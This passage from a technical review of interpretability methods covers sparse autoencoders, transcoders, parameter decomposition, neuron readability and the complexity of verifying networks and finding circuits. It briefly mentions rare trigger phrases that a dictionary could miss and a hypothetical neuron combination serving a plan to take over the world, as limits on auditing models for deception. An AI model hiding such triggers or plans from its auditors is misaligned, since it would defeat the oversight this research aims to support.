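Normalisation causes a milder problem. Most of it is linear, and researchers can merge that part into the neighbouring matrices. The remaining step divides the stream by a measure of its spread, so a larger output from one head changes the scale of every other contribution. If the scale is held fixed, the paths still add up, but Elhage and colleagues note that paths through different layers become hard to compare.

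MLP layers are the main obstacle to an exact expansion, because a neuron's output for a sum of inputs is not generally the sum of its outputs for each input. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. We can still expand the input to a neuron in the first MLP layer exactly, and the effect of the last MLP layer on the scores is linear. Between two MLP layers, however, the expansion stops at every neuron. In a standard transformer, MLP layers contain about two-thirds of the parameters, and many attention heads interact with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected their method to explain less than a third of a normal model's parameters.

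*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) extends the expansion through MLP layers by considering only very small changes to an input. Let v be a small change to the stream, and let A and M stand for the attention and MLP layers' linear responses to it. The effect of one attention layer and one MLP layer is then

(I + M)(I + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv,

where I leaves the change as it is. The four terms show how much of the effect bypasses both layers, passes through one of them or passes through both. The method also covers changes in the attention weights, which the frozen expansion leaves out.

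This expansion is exact only in the limit of tiny changes. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron rises by 0.5 from −0.1, its output rises from 0 to 0.4. The expansion predicts no change, because the neuron's slope at −0.1 is 0.

### From tokens to features

The token tables work well in small models because attention heads there mostly handle individual tokens. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, who led the original project, restated the framework in terms of features. In his version, a copying head turns a feature X into "say X", and a previous-token head turns X into "the previous token was X". He explained that the eigenvalue test was reasonable because token embeddings in small models roughly correspond to simple features.

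In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant and an error. A raw attention score multiplies the streams at the query and key positions, so it becomes a sum over pairs of these parts, one from each position. The sum equals the score exactly only because it includes the error terms, which have no readable meaning.

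The method was tested on a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which the model correctly completes with "Sally". The heads matched the word before the name, but they also attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of a set of heads made the model predict generic aunts' names instead.

The set contained roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. The researchers suspect that they needed so many because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the attention weights of the heads they were not changing, they needed fewer than half as many. An explanation that names one induction head could therefore be correct and still miss others that would take over its function.

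Kamath and colleagues also ran into the growing number of paths. They avoided it by describing the residual stream in terms of features after every layer, so that each step between descriptions passes through at most one attention head. But the steps through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and each description relies on an autoencoder that may be wrong. The method also doesn't automatically show which competing positions kept a head from attending elsewhere, because it explains the raw attention scores and not the softmax applied to them.

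Other researchers have looked for shorter descriptions of attention. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes interactions between features as rules, in which an output feature rises or falls when one feature follows another in the text. Writing these rules requires having already found the features. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. They write that researchers still lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

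A head can also do several unrelated jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier research had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also connected the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". In the examples, it seemed to connect the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tested the years one by one in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown this limit.

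Another head seemed to attend to whatever did not belong with the rest. Each of 185 test sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. In ordinary text, however, many examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some did not involve places at all.

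Researchers can train a transcoder to replace an MLP layer, with units that are easier to interpret and that reproduce much of the original computation. Luger and colleagues write that they do not know how to do the same for attention. An MLP neuron always writes in one direction of the residual stream, but an attention head can write in dozens, and may need many of them even for a single function. Several existing methods split a head's output into single directions. This may separate unrelated functions, but it can also break a single behaviour, such as copying, into many pieces.

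## Choosing the parts, and what each choice leaves unexplained

Path expansion stops at the MLP layers, so to continue the analysis through them, researchers have to choose the parts in which to describe the computation. They can use the neurons as they are, fit new parts to a layer's activations or to its inputs and outputs, or divide up the weights. Anything the chosen parts fail to capture remains unexplained, and a proof about the parts does not cover it.

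### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers avoid using neurons as the parts because of superposition. For example, suppose a network stores three features in a two-dimensional space, as arrows of length 1 that point 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activations and its arrow, then apply a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are active, their readings drop to 0.5. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out and every reading is 0.

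*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, compares ways of recovering features from a layer's activations. For a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number of features active at once. A search for the smallest set of features that would produce the activations can succeed with a width that grows only in proportion to that number.

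A sparse autoencoder reads features with a linear map followed by a simple function, and it has to learn the directions from a large collection of activations. It computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Df + b,

where x is a list of activations, f holds the values of the dictionary's units and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one unit. In the basic version, training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

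‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity so that only a few units respond to any one input. λ sets the balance between the two. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

The autoencoder discards the difference x − x̂, known as the error term. Training makes this difference small on average, but the average can stay small even if the autoencoder misses a rare feature. Suppose the activations have an average squared length of 100, and a trigger phrase that occurs at one position in a million adds a direction with a squared length of 0.5. Leaving that direction out of the dictionary raises the average squared error by only 0.0000005, so training does little to push the dictionary to include it.

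Researchers also measure how the error affects the model's predictions. They replace the activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7%, and a loss of 3.02 to one of 4.9%.

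Small differences in loss can represent a lot of training, because models improve slowly towards the end. "Pretraining compute recovered" therefore expresses loss as a share of the original model's training computation. If a model with reconstructed activations predicts text only as well as the original did after 10% of its training computation, it scores 10%. GPT-4 scored 10% in 2024 when OpenAI's researchers replaced a single layer's activations with the output of a 16-million-unit autoencoder. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a comparison for its own method, which divides up the weights.

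The units themselves can also be misleading. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two known problems, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones, so the list of parts depends on the dictionary's size. In absorption, a general unit fails to activate where a more specific unit does. For example, a unit for words that start with "s" might not respond to "short" if that word has its own unit. An auditor who watches only the general unit would miss the exception.

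### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Even a perfect autoencoder would only describe the contents of a layer's activations. It would not explain how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next. A per-layer transcoder addresses this by learning to imitate the layer. For an input x, it approximates the output as

MLP(x) ≈ Σₖ ReLU(wₖ · x + cₖ) dₖ.

Unit k reads the input along wₖ and, if active, writes along dₖ. The right-hand side has the same form as an MLP layer with ReLU neurons, but it has many more units, and a penalty keeps most of them at zero. The error is the difference between the two sides.

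A unit in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but has a separate output direction for that layer and for every later one. The transcoder therefore approximates the third MLP layer's output as a sum of contributions from units in the first, second and third layers. If a model strengthens the same feature in several layers in a row, one such unit can replace a chain of similar ones. These transcoders are large. The one in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, has 589,824 units for the 12-layer GPT-2 Small.

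A replacement model is a network in which more readable approximations, such as transcoders, take the place of some original components. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers used replacement models to draw attribution graphs, which show how the units influence one another on a single prompt. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, normalisation scales and MLP outputs.
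2. Run the transcoder on the same prompt. For each MLP layer, add an error node equal to the recorded output minus the transcoder's output.
3. Hold the recorded attention weights and scales fixed. The raw input to each unit is now an exact sum of contributions from earlier units, tokens, error nodes and constants.
4. Remove the weakest nodes and connections until the graph is small enough to read.

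In the example about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "say Austin" unit might have a raw input of 5. The "Texas" unit might contribute 3 of this, the "capital" unit 1.5 and the error nodes 0.5. As in Kamath and colleagues' breakdown of attention scores, the total is exact only because it includes the errors. The errors differ from prompt to prompt, so the graph gives no bound for prompts nobody has run.

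Bushnaq and colleagues add that an attribution graph is not a computational graph. A connection records how strongly one part influenced another on a given prompt, but not the function that relates them. Nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone, so the explanation remains incomplete even for that prompt.

Graphs that estimate influence from slopes can also get the size of that influence wrong. Suppose an attention head gives two positions raw scores of 10 and 0. Softmax turns the first score into a weight of 0.99995. Softmax is so flat there that extrapolating from the slope gives a drop of only 0.0005 for lowering the first score to 0. The weight actually falls to 0.5, a drop about a thousand times as large.

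A replacement model might produce the right outputs by a different method from the original, and good predictions alone do not rule this out. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the replacement's layers are much wider and often use a different kind of unit, so it can carry out computations that the original architecture could not.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the original architecture and describes its weights as a sum of simpler parts. The first version that relied on ablation was Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, scaled better, and researchers applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. Bushnaq and colleagues built on it to develop adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which they used to decompose an entire small language model.

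VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σₖ uₖvₖᵀ + Δ.

Each term uₖvₖᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures how much of the direction vₖ is in the input and outputs that much of the direction uₖ. It has rank one, so it is the simplest kind of nonzero matrix. The matrix Δ contains whatever the subcomponents miss, so the subcomponents and Δ always add up exactly to the original weights.

VPD can split a matrix into more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows it to handle superposition. For example, suppose a layer has three ReLU neurons, each of which reads one of the three arrows from the two-dimensional example. Its matrix has only two columns, but we can split it into three subcomponents, one per arrow. If only the first feature is active, the neurons receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLUs output 1, 0 and 0. Removing all or part of the second and third subcomponents doesn't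 change the output, because the ReLU replaces any negative number with 0. If the first two features are active, the neurons receive 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so only the third subcomponent can be removed without changing the output.

In this example the subcomponents coincide with the neurons, but they do not have to. In attention layers, they typically span several heads. One pair of subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found detects "it" followed by certain forms of "to be", which helps the model distinguish uses of "it is".

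VPD has to estimate which subcomponents the model needs at each position in a text. A separate transformer takes the original model's activations as input and gives each subcomponent a causal importance gₖ between 0 and 1. If gₖ is 0, we should be able to remove the subcomponent at that position, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and if gₖ is 1, the subcomponent has to stay.

To test these estimates, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask mₖ:

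W′ = Σₖ mₖuₖvₖᵀ + m₀Δ, with gₖ ≤ mₖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ m₀ ≤ 1.

The output should stay nearly the same for *every* permitted combination of masks, not only when we remove all the unimportant parts together. Two parts that add +3 and −3 to the same score would pass the easier test of removing everything at once, because their effects cancel. Removing either one alone would still change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example of why the strict version matters. Someone could invent a separate component for every training text, choose its weights to reproduce the model's output on that text, and declare it unimportant everywhere else. This decomposition would reconstruct the training outputs perfectly, but it would be a lookup table and wouldn't explain anything about how the model works. It fails the strict test because the invented components interfere with one another when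 some are left in place.

VPD measures a change in output by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the original model's probability for each possible next token, q is the masked model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two agree completely. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- *Stochastic reconstruction* is the divergence when VPD picks the masks at random from the permitted range.
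- *Adversarial reconstruction* is the divergence when an optimiser adjusts the masks to make it as large as possible.
- *Importance minimality* adds up gₖᵖ over all subcomponents and positions, where the exponent p is a positive setting. It keeps the number of important parts small.
- *Frequency minimality* adds up gₖᵖ log₂(1 + nₖ), where nₖ is the total of gₖᵖ over a whole batch of texts. It penalises parts that the model needs often.
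- *Delta size* is the squared size of Δ, which pushes the subcomponents to account for as much of the weights as possible.

The frequency term discourages parts with several unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at 1,000 positions and 0 elsewhere. Its penalty is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. Splitting the job between two subcomponents that each cover 500 of those positions lowers the total penalty to about 8,970. Even with this term, some subcomponents still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along vₖ or in the opposite direction.

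### How much of the model the subcomponents recover

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and used VPD to decompose its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and back, which hold more than half of the parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, but VPD used only 9,972. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) had a causal importance above 0 at any one position.

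The cross-entropy loss depends on how the masks treat the unimportant parts. All the masked versions below leave out Δ.

| Version of the model | Cross-entropy loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
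| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% is the score of a version that keeps every subcomponent and so amounts to the original weights with a small error. It doesn't measure how well a short explanation works. A person might try to read the version that keeps only the roughly 205 subcomponents with an importance above 0, but that version predicts text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. We also need the original model's activations before we can run it, because the importance network uses them to decide which subcomponents to keep.

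The comparison with GPT-4 favours VPD, which recovers 8% to 27% while masking parts of the whole model. The older autoencoder recovered 10% while replacing one layer. The comparison is loose because the two models differ enormously in size and the measure also depends on how efficiently each original model used its training computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders trained on the same 67-million-parameter model, replacing all four MLP layers at once. When each method used its standard training objective, VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objective, although VPD was still less sensitive to the choice of objective.

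Because the parts are weights, researchers can test an explanation by editing them. Bushnaq and colleagues changed a subcomponent involved in predicting emoticons so that the model would favour the letter "o" at those points. The edit worked but had side effects, and conventional fine-tuning did better. They acknowledge picking an easy case, in which only a few subcomponents dealt exclusively with emoticons.

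### Searching for the worst ablation

The adversarial test shows that this decomposition is far from a guarantee. An optimiser searched for harmful masks over 128 texts of 512 tokens each, and could change only the parts that the importance estimates allowed it to remove. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

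For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. By step 160, the optimiser had given the model a higher divergence than that by removing only supposedly unimportant parts.

A certificate would need an upper bound on the divergence over all permitted masks. Every search result is a lower bound, because a better search might find something worse. The divergence of 0.83 found after 20 steps was therefore not a certificate, and the longer searches showed that the worst case was at least 48 times as large. We cannot assume, then, that the parts labelled unimportant can be removed in any combination without effect. This does not show that the model fails on any input, since nobody removes its weights in normal use.

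Some sensitivity of this kind may be unavoidable. At an average position, about 9,767 subcomponents are unimportant, though each is active on some other input. Suppose each one randomly raises or lowers a score by 0.01. Most of these changes cancel, so together they typically shift the score by about 1. An adversary that keeps only the ones that raise the score can shift it by nearly 49. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore do not want complete robustness, because demanding it could rule out short explanations that are accurate in almost every practical case. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform.

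For verification, the answer depends on the claim. If an explanation keeps a set S of parts and drops the rest, its user needs a bound on the error from dropping exactly those parts, for every input in the specified range. The losses in the table are averages and do not provide one. Combining explanations requires more. If S₁ explains the output on text x₁ and S₂ explains it on x₂, then keeping both sets should still give nearly the same output on each:

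f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂).

Without this, correct explanations of how the model handles single texts would not add up to an explanation of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

### Using the neurons as they are

Using neurons as the parts requires no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error. Someone still has to decide which neurons matter and what each one does, so any loss occurs in those steps. Until recently, most researchers thought a circuit made of neurons would be far too large to be useful.

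Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". For each of four sentence types, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their average activations and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

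Let m be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a model M is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where ∅ means that every neuron is set to its average. If the full model gives a difference of 6, the circuit 5.4 and the fully ablated model 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. It should be close to 0, since the behaviour should disappear without the circuit.

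About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and sparse autoencoders needed about as many units. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also improved the results with a better scoring method, which multiplies a neuron's change in activation by its estimated effect on m. The estimate comes from a version of the model that holds attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed, but they ran the final tests on the original model.

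They also repeated the Dallas example in an instruction-tuned version of Llama and found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the answer, so finding intermediate steps of this kind does not always require a dictionary.

The circuits cover only part of the computation, though. Ablation applied only to the MLP neurons, so the attention layers ran in full. The sentences also followed four templates. Faithfulness is an average, so a circuit could score 1 by giving a difference of 12 on half the sentences and 0 on the rest when the full model gives 6 on all of them.

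### Are most neurons readable?

A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand if each neuron has several unrelated functions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons don't. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped write the 2020 article that made the neuron that responds to both cats and cars famous, but he now thinks the field misread that evidence.

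He now interprets the neuron as detecting a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car share. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* mentions a 30 October revision to the essay, which clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape connects them.

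The same 2020 article described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing "car" there for later use. Cammarata writes that no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination. He also retrained the image model, InceptionV1, with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. He now considers 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, whereas he had earlier found almost no readable neurons there.

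He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out into related meanings during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To someone who sees only the finished neuron, the first and last meanings look unrelated.

The estimates for language models are preliminary. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI counted 1.7% of them as interpretable. The Hindustan Times reported that he now estimates, using newer AI tools, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are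 not yet understood.

With a sample of 500, chance alone could shift the 70% by about four percentage points either way. The choice of what to count as one job probably matters more. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on this choice and on how weak an activation to include. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, considers the work important but notes that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a direct comparison. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, and a technical companion paper had not yet appeared when the first reactions came out.

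Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures. A broad enough description can fit almost any set of images if it is written after seeing them. A better test would be to write the description first and then check whether it predicts the neuron's responses, including weak ones, to new inputs.

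The dispute about neurons leaves open whether superposition exists elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, where she thinks interference would cause too much noise. She also worked on VPD, and points out that it found fewer live MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. Even with the attention layers included, there are only 9,972 live subcomponents, compared with 12,288 MLP neurons. This evidence comes from one small model, and the count would not include anything the decomposition missed.

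Directions overlap at the output end of the residual stream. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes how Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore measured this in open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model represents tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' directions overlap. The overlap is proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width, as their theory of superposition predicts. So even if MLP neurons were readable, researchers would still need to find directions in the residual stream that connects them.

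The success of autoencoders does not prove that neurons store features in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and that a neuron can have several meanings for other reasons.

Cammarata expects understanding to get easier as it accumulates, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. He therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for a vague concept such as deception. If he is right, the search could take less work and the interpreter would no longer need a dictionary, but someone would still have to show that the map is complete.

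Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee this. In an example the Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Even if each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had a correct label, there would still be about 47 billion pairs to check, and far more combinations of three or more. A guarantee would need an argument that covers all these combinations without listing each one.

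## How hard it is to find a circuit, and whether there is only one

A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible subsets of neurons, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and any of them could be the circuit behind a behaviour. Searching a huge number of candidates can still be quick if there is a way to avoid checking each one. A librarian can alphabetise a hundred books in a few minutes, even though they can be arranged in more than 10¹⁵⁷ orders. Computational complexity theory studies which problems have such a shortcut and which seem to have none.

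### Solving, checking and proving a negative

A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n². These problems form the class P. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that anyone can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each letter makes a formula such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)" true. With 300 letters there are 2³⁰⁰ choices, but anyone who finds one that works can prove it by writing it down.

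A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would give us a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP, as SAT does. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has a short certificate. One example is whether a formula is false for every choice of values for its letters. A single choice that makes the formula true proves the answer is "no", but when the answer is "yes", there may be no short proof. Most computer scientists expect that NP and coNP differ. If they do, the hardest problems in coNP, called coNP-complete, have some "yes" answers with no short certificate.

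Some hard problems become manageable when one number stays small. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two problems about networks. Suppose 1,000 people attend a conference, and 9,000 pairs of them know each other. The first problem is to find ten people such that every one of those pairs includes at least one of them. An algorithm can do this in roughly 2¹⁰ × 10,000 steps, or about ten million. The exponential part depends only on the size of the group, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable. The second problem is to find a clique, meaning ten people who all know one another. Trying every group of ten takes 2.6 × 10²³ attempts, and researchers believe that no algorithm can confine the explosive growth to the size of the group. A problem at least as hard as finding cliques in this sense is called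 W[1]-hard, or fixed-parameter intractable.

### Proving that a network has no bad input

Katz, Barrett and colleagues stated in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the original proof and closed them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

The proof turns a formula into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not a" is 1 − a, and "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. The sum of the results for all the bracketed parts of a formula is the number that are true. One of the gaps concerned inputs between 0 and 1, which a network accepts but a formula does not. A few extra neurons can exclude them, because ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a) equals ½ only if a is 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the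 sum ever reaches its maximum could therefore solve SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer, one output and only three different values for the weights and biases.

A bad input is a short certificate that a network is unsafe. Deciding whether a network has no bad inputs is coNP-complete, so unless NP equals coNP, some true safety statements have no short certificate.

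This also limits what reverse engineering can achieve. If every safe network had an explanation of moderate length from which a simple program could quickly derive that the network is safe, the explanation and derivation together would be a short certificate of safety, and NP would equal coNP. That equality is widely believed to be false, so we should expect some safe networks to have no such explanation, however good the tools become.

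But these theorems do not show that any particular network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One was that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which can each be on or off, so the verifier might have had to check 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice it could skip many of the neurons during its search. Earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden neurons, and today's verifiers can prove some local properties of networks with millions of parameters.

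Barceló and colleagues used computational complexity to test the common belief that some kinds of model are easier to interpret than others. They compared neural networks with perceptrons, which compare one weighted sum with a threshold, and with decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that look at each input at most once on any path. They asked, among other things, how hard it is to check whether a few facts settle a decision, as when an applicant's income is enough for a bank to refuse a loan whatever the rest of the form says. This check takes polynomial time for a perceptron or a decision diagram but is coNP-complete for a neural network. Finding the smallest set of facts that settles a decision is easy for a perceptron, NP-complete for a decision diagram, even though anyone can follow one, and harder still for a neural network.

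### The complexity of finding circuits

Barceló and colleagues asked which parts of the *input* explain a decision. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham asked the corresponding questions about neurons. They analysed multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the kind of network in a transformer's MLP layers. They considered both circuits that must work for known inputs and circuits that must work for every possible input.

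| Query | What it asks for | Known inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | A limited number of neurons that give the same output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimal sufficient circuit | The same, with no neuron that could be dropped | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Ablation | A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
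| Clamping | A limited number of neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | A limited number of neurons that carry over another input's output along with its activations | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit | A limited number of neurons, at least one of which appears in every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
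| Counting | The number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Concept neurons | Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be indispensable | Polynomial time | Open |

#P is a class of counting problems, and researchers believe the hardest of them are harder than anything in NP. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and contains questions of the form "is there a circuit that works for every input?" Even if we had the right circuit, we would still have to prove that no input makes it differ from the network. For known inputs, we only have to run the circuit and the network and compare their outputs, and we can translate the search for a circuit into a SAT problem, which existing solvers often handle well in practice.

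*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, shows why the search is hard. It turns the clique problem into a four-layer network with one neuron per person, one per pair of acquaintances and two more. The conference would give a network of 10,002 neurons. That network has a sufficient circuit of 57 neurons exactly when ten people all know one another. The circuit consists of ten neurons for the people, 45 for the pairs among them and the two extra ones. The network always has four layers, so keeping networks shallow does not remove the difficulty. Looking only for small circuits does not remove it either.

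Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest does not make the search much easier. Suppose an algorithm always found a circuit with at most five neurons more than the smallest. We could join six copies of a network so that a circuit for the whole has to contain a circuit for each copy. With at most five surplus neurons among six copies, at least one copy would have none, and its circuit would be an exact solution for the original network. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out methods that can get within any percentage we choose of the smallest size, though this leaves open a method that always stays within, say, a factor of three. Under widely held conjectures, they also rule out algorithms that are right with high probability, or for all but a few networks.

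A circuit is much easier to find if we require only that it give the network's answer and contain at least one neuron whose removal changes that answer. Such a circuit is called quasi-minimal. Take a network with a million neurons that answers "yes" to an input and would answer "no" if we removed them all. We put the neurons in any order and remove the first half. If the answer is still "yes", we remove half of the rest. If it is "no", we put back half of those we removed. Repeating this finds a quasi-minimal circuit in only about 20 runs, but the circuit may still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that do nothing for this input.

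Checking robustness is also manageable when the chosen set of neurons is small. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, and a computer can try them all on a known input.

### Why heuristics can still work

Researchers find circuits in language models with heuristics, methods that often work but come with no guarantee. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced a well-known one, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC treats the model as a graph of attention heads and MLP layers and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the signal with one recorded on a different prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change. If they change by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection from the circuit.

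Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 Small with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. The model's graph has about 32,000 connections and so roughly 10⁹⁶³³ possible subgraphs, but ACDC tests each connection only once. It kept 68 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

ACDC was less reliable on two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. It did poorly when it replaced signals with those from other prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. It was possible to tell which setting to trust only because the programs were known.

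Adolfi and colleagues attribute this mixed record to the kind of circuit ACDC finds. A polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it can find quasi-minimal ones, which reproduce the behaviour on the tested inputs and contain at least one part that matters. That is often enough to make them interesting, but they may also contain superfluous parts and fail on new inputs. Guaranteeing that a circuit works across a whole region of inputs is a harder problem.

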